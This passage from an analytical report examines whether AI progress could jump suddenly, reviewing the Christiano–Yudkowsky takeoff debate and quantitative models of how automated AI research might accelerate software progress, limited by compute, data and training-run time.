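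Earlier AI trends were also fairly smooth. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The most noticeable point, in 2008, was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet wasn't a ten-year jump in image recognition either, although the ImageNet contest had only two years of earlier results to compare with.

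DeepSeek's models show how ordinary progress can look like a sudden jump. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% after the company released R1 in January 2025, partly because its underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, had cost so little to train. Amodei calculated that a year of normal progress would make a model of the same quality three to four times cheaper. He also thought V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models on the scaling curve, so an eightfold drop in cost would have been on trend. Amodei runs a competitor, but the calculation depends only on his fourfold yearly rate and his judgement of V3's quality.

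### Whether weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that the path to very powerful AI will be fairly smooth. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His main reason is that if it is worth spending a given sum to train an AI that could transform the world, it was almost certainly worth spending half as much six months earlier on a slightly weaker one, so someone will already have built the weaker one.

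Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions usually exist but denies that they have proportionally weaker effects. His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, about 0.005% of the original number remain after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Yudkowsky adds that no cryptocurrency before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI methods but broke the trend in computer Go.

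They also disagree about why humans achieved so much more than chimpanzees with similar brains. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, whereas AI developers work directly on making systems useful. Yudkowsky replies that the case still shows a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities. Grace's survey gives Christiano some support, since trends in overall performance had fewer jumps than trends in secondary features. But only six of the survey's trends measured the performance of a product, and its two AI trends are too few to settle the question.

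Steven Byrnes sides with Yudkowsky, but doesn't think a jump requires AI that improves itself. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that once a brain-like method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. A laboratory with 300 researchers could do that much work in about five weeks if they could divide it perfectly. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs of great commercial value rarely go undiscovered for years, but lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases.

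Ryan Greenblatt's reply to *Foom & Doom 1* is close to Christiano's view. Greenblatt expects early versions of a new method to need perhaps 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, and he expects removing that inefficiency to take a while. Developers could also make the new method useful sooner by combining it with language models or training it to imitate human text. Byrnes answers that imitation would hinder such a system, and that a mixture would probably be no better than a language model. He thinks a brain-like system becomes impressive only when it is almost finished.

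Another reader objected that evolution improves brains in small steps, so each part of the human learning algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. But people who copy a finished design may assemble the parts in a different order. Someone who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might find that nothing worked until the last piece was in place.

Go programs give a rough idea of how quickly AI can pass through the human range. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best human. If computation grows tenfold a year, that takes 1.5 to 2.5 years. Greenblatt expects slower returns for AI in general, with each tenfold increase in computation adding about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability once systems match the best people. At that rate, covering the same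 distance of 5.5 standard deviations would take 4.6 years. If Byrnes is right about a gain of four orders of magnitude from one idea, that idea would cover most of the distance at once.

### Gains that grow with scale, and unused hardware

A gain that grows with scale can arrive gradually. Researchers test a new method in small models, where the advantage is modest, and then scale it up step by step. The Transformer's advantage rose from 77-fold to 352-fold between 2017 and 2023, a factor of 1.29 a year, which is easy to miss within a trend of tenfold growth.

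Because of this growth, a later discovery would cause a larger jump. If nobody had found the Transformer until 2023, the 352-fold gain, worth 2.5 years, would have been available at once. If the gain kept growing as computation to the power 0.28, it would reach about 9,000-fold, or nearly four years, at the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of the largest runs in 2026. This extrapolation goes far beyond any data. Larger budgets also make such an idea easier to notice, as Forethought argues, so a long delay becomes less likely as the potential jump grows.

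Unused hardware can magnify a late discovery in another way. Yudkowsky imagines a developer who gets an exciting result and immediately puts 100 times more computation into it. Training budgets growing 4.1-fold a year would take 3.3 years to increase that much, but a company that already owns the chips can make the change in weeks. The new method would then seem to appear suddenly, even if it had been improving steadily. A method that matches language models at a thousandth of the frontier budget has much more room to be scaled up this way than one already running on most of a company's chips.

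Large clusters also let people run an inefficient version of a new method sooner. Greenblatt expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The earlier estimate for Byrnes's method was about 10²³ FLOP, so a version 1,000 times less efficient would need about 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a tenth of the largest runs of 2026. Whether the method arrives gradually or in a jump therefore depends on whether anyone would use that much compute on an unfinished version. Christiano's economic argument implies that someone would if the weaker system could already earn money. If Byrnes is right that the weaker system would do nothing language models can't, there would be little reason to run it.

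### Putting odds on it

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, but it leaves the question open. Christiano expects a gradual path but still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is much higher than AI Impacts' 1% per decade, partly because a fast takeoff can also come from automated research speeding itself up, with no single large idea.

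Based on the record of past AI ideas, the chance that one idea produces a jump of four years or more in the next decade is at most about 6%, and lower if the gain arrives in stages. A reader who thinks Byrnes might be right would add to that. In 2025 he guessed that human-level AI would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. If he is right and every year in that window is equally likely, the chance that it arrives in the decade from late 2026 is about 30%. A reader who gives his account a 10% chance of being right would add three percentage points, and one who gives it 50% would add 15. The evidence for a brain-like method is too thin to say which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

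## Estimating how fast automated research could use up the headroom

AI progress could also speed up without any single large idea, if AI systems take over the research that finds ideas. A better algorithm lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find further improvements, which let it run more researchers still. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case in which this loop keeps accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. The loop affects how quickly the headroom runs out, without adding to it. The speed depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

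### The equation for research output

Most models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology. Forethought's simulation, by Davidson and Houlden, applies it to AI software:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, R is research input and a is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time raises their output only 1.5-fold (2^0.6). The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of S lowers the growth rate from a given research input by 16% (2^(−0.25) = 0.84).

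Research input combines labour L with computation for experiments C:

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

Davidson and Houlden set α at 0.5. Once AI does all the research, L is proportional to S, because software twice as good supplies twice as much labour. C stays fixed. Putting both into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β), so progress accelerates if λα is larger than β. The ratio of the two is the return to research effort:

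r = λα / β

r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort improves software 2.3-fold, which supplies more than enough labour to double the effort again. If r is 0.6, software improves only 1.5-fold, and each round is slower than the one before.

### How long each doubling takes

Writing p for λα, Davidson and Houlden get a simple rule for the time that software takes to double:

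next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Their central value for p is 0.3. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last. With r = 0.6, each takes 1.15 times as long, so the eleventh doubling takes four times as long as the first.

To get a starting point for the rule, Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured by the research labour it can supply, has recently doubled every three months. They then estimate how much faster it would improve once AI could replace each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. In their equation, the extra copies speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the faster thinking by 30^0.5, or 5.5, which multiply to about 15. Five AI researchers in a survey gave answers implying a speed-up of about 10 when asked for the overall effect, and 28 when asked about each source separately. Davidson and Houlden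 settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

An eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. If r then stayed at 1.2, the formula would give infinitely many doublings, and so infinitely good software, in only 11 months.

### Running into the limit

To rule that out, Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the effective limit, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can automate the research. With their median distance of 11 orders of magnitude, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after 1.8 orders of magnitude, a sixth of the way to the limit. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

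The acceleration in this median case is small. Davidson and Houlden count a tenfold gain in effective compute as one year of recent AI progress. They credit software with half of that progress, so one year of AI progress equals two years of software gains, or eight doublings. The 11 orders of magnitude are then 88 doublings, and r reaches 1 after about 15. By the update rule, the pace has risen by only about 30% by then, less than five months after the start.

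Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn from their ranges and concluded that automated research would probably (about 60%) compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and that compressing ten years into one is unlikely (about 20%). The table compares their results with what would happen if the initial speed-up stayed constant, with no feedback. Because only software improves, three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

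| Outcome | Speed-up of software needed | Chance if the initial speed-up lasts | Chance in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | 6 | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 20 | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18 | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 60 | 0% | 12% |

The one-year odds therefore depend almost entirely on the guess that the initial speed-up is between 2 and 32. Feedback doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months, but it has little effect over a whole year because the loop speeds up in some simulations and slows down in others.

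In a variant that starts before full automation, with software further from its limit and a median r of 1.7, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden call the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they leave out growth in the number of chips, which would add to progress.

### Whether r exceeds 1

The central value of r, 1.2, comes from a chain of adjustments. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden double this figure to 2.8 because a developer can turn a saving in training computation into a more capable model, which they think is worth more than extra copies of the old one. They raise it to 4 for gains made after pretraining. Then they lower it to 3, because computation for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7, because some past gains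 needed ever larger training runs. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for software improvements made by people before the loop starts. Each step is a judgement, and omitting only the first adjustment would halve r to 0.6.

Tadepalli objects to adding up all AI labour as if enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. In a model from October 2026, he separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each unit of computation on those tasks. Each has its own return, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1. If capability lags, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. If efficiency lags, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

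Tadepalli calculates the efficiency return by dividing the yearly growth of software efficiency by the yearly growth of research staff, both in natural logarithms. Efficiency grows by 0.92 a year (2.5-fold) and staff by 0.86 (2.4-fold), so the return is 1.07.

The capability return is based on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software. These figures give a capability return of 3.45.

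Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not a probability, because the inputs are noisy and describe the past. Efficiency gave the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth.

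The estimates behind the rate of efficiency progress differ widely. Using only the fall in prices at a fixed test score would give a return of 1.36 (1.17/0.86), while using only the part of past gains that doesn't depend on scale would give 0.10 (0.09/0.86). Tadepalli's model also leaves out computation for experiments. Counting it as a research input raises the divisor from 0.86 to 1.15, the top of his range, and lowers the return to 0.80.

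Tadepalli also collects other published estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Evidence | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli (efficiency) | Prices and training efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
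| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so the published evidence can't say whether the loop would speed up or die away.

### The time each round takes

These equations treat feedback as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each round takes the generation time. He proves that capability can't reach infinity by a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. A fixed generation time allows only a finite number of rounds before any date, however large the gain from each round.

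Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the last. An infinite number of rounds would then fit into 24 months. If no round can take less than one month, only five finish in that time. If each round doubles capability, those five rounds multiply it by 32, and it then doubles every month.

Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but he expects such short loops to run out of gains quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI shortens each round, then continue at a fast but constant rate, and finally level off. That could still be dangerous, because a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year.

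Davidson and Houlden tested part of this problem. In one variant, whenever the pace of software progress doubles, the laboratory uses one doubling of software efficiency to halve the length of its training runs. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. But they set no minimum length for a run. The median time to the first doubling is 11 days, and even at that pace software would double about eight times during a three-month training run. A minimum would matter most in the simulations with high r, which produce most of the extreme bursts.

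Ord adds that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period, because the outcome depends on returns at levels of software that nobody has reached. An r above 1 today is weak evidence for an explosion.

### Computation for experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several inputs that could slow recursive self-improvement, including human labour, data, and computation for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. Computation for experiments has received the most attention, because the number of automated researchers would grow much faster than the supply of chips they need to test ideas.

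The amount of computation that past ideas needed is one guide to how fast automated research could proceed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of them needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical operations. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more computation than GPT-2's training took, or with no more than eight H100 chips. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips.

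This suggests that a shortage of chips would slow automated research without stopping it. But the figures are probably too low, because Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea and missed failed attempts and most later tests at scale. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, that amount also grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. A cluster that performs 10²¹ FLOP per second could run about 31,000 experiments of that size a year, which is very few for the equivalent of 900,000 researchers.

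How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computation. Davidson and Houlden assume σ is 1. The table shows what happens to research input when labour grows 900-fold and computation stays the same, if both start out equally important.

| σ | Growth in research input | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Labour can't replace computation |
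| 0.5 | 2-fold | Labour replaces a little, then stops helping |
| 1 | 30-fold | Every extra bit of labour helps, at a falling rate |
| 2.58 | about 300-fold | Labour replaces computation easily |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the labs used much more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. But experiments have to grow with the best models. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

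Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, software can grow explosively only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 data points and no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that every laboratory always spent a third as much on it as on training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which weakens the estimate near zero more than the other one. On the other hand, they point out that if the first version were right, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it did.

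Eth and Davidson reply to the worry about experiments that better algorithms also let experiments use less compute. This helps with tests of a fixed size but not with tests at the frontier, because the same improvement makes the frontier model more powerful too. Davidson and Houlden reply more convincingly that software has kept improving even though growing budgets have not increased the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. That record makes a σ of exactly zero hard to believe.

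### Larger training runs

Holding the chips fixed also rules out gains that appear only in larger training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that software progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r and could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 for r already includes a cut of this kind, from 3 to 1.7, so halving it again would count the problem twice. The cut may still be too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about 20-fold in very small runs over the decade to 2023, against 3,360-fold at the frontier, or 37% as much on a logarithmic scale. Replacing Davidson and Houlden's factor of 9/16 with 0.37 lowers r from 1.2 to about 0.8. However, r could be higher because automated researchers would start at today's largest scale, where people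 have tried far fewer ideas than in small models.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (a different Barnett from the one who catalogued the innovations) are even more sceptical. According to Davidson and Houlden, they doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. The two sides are closer than they look, because at Davidson and Houlden's median values the acceleration ends after 1.8 orders of magnitude, although fast progress continues for much longer.

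### Data

Much of the measured software progress has come from better data, so a shortage of it could also slow the loop. Forethought's essay argues that a shortage wouldn't stop the acceleration, because software progress includes getting the same ability from less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments.

The essay gives more weight to two other problems. The first is that developers now improve their data partly by paying experts for worked examples and by building training tasks from human-written software. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes computation. The second problem is that new methods will arrive without textbooks, forum answers or human-written code. Current models rely on millions of such documents to understand the Transformer, so they may be worse at using their own inventions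 than at using human ones.

Forethought expects both problems to slow every stage by about the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, each is still shorter than the one before. In the update rule, this lengthens the first doubling and leaves r unchanged. Forethought would be surprised if data made the explosion take more than twice as long.

The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If good examples become harder to make each time AI improves, r falls. Past progress is a poor guide to whether this will happen, because developers made most of their gains by selecting and imitating human work. Forethought also accepts that a lack of data might considerably delay the start of the loop, since few records exist of how good researchers choose what to try.

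### What laboratories report

By late 2026, three leading laboratories had published measurements of their own automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and 25% of the work of writing code that runs models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on agents.

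Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far each was automated.

Google DeepMind looked at results instead. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. At the end of November, however, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, as saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in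 recent gains.

These findings are compatible, because automating part of the work speeds up the whole much less than it speeds up that part. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). An increase of that size could easily be too small to see in a noisy index, or only make up for ideas getting harder to find. That speedup also fits the speedrun experiments, in which AI agents were cheaper than people for at most the first 1% of improvement.

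By the same arithmetic, AI would have to do half of the work to produce a twofold speed-up, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, and 87.5% to produce their median, an eightfold speed-up. If Anthropic's share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass half in early 2027. The remaining work is probably harder to automate, so that date is more likely too early than too late.
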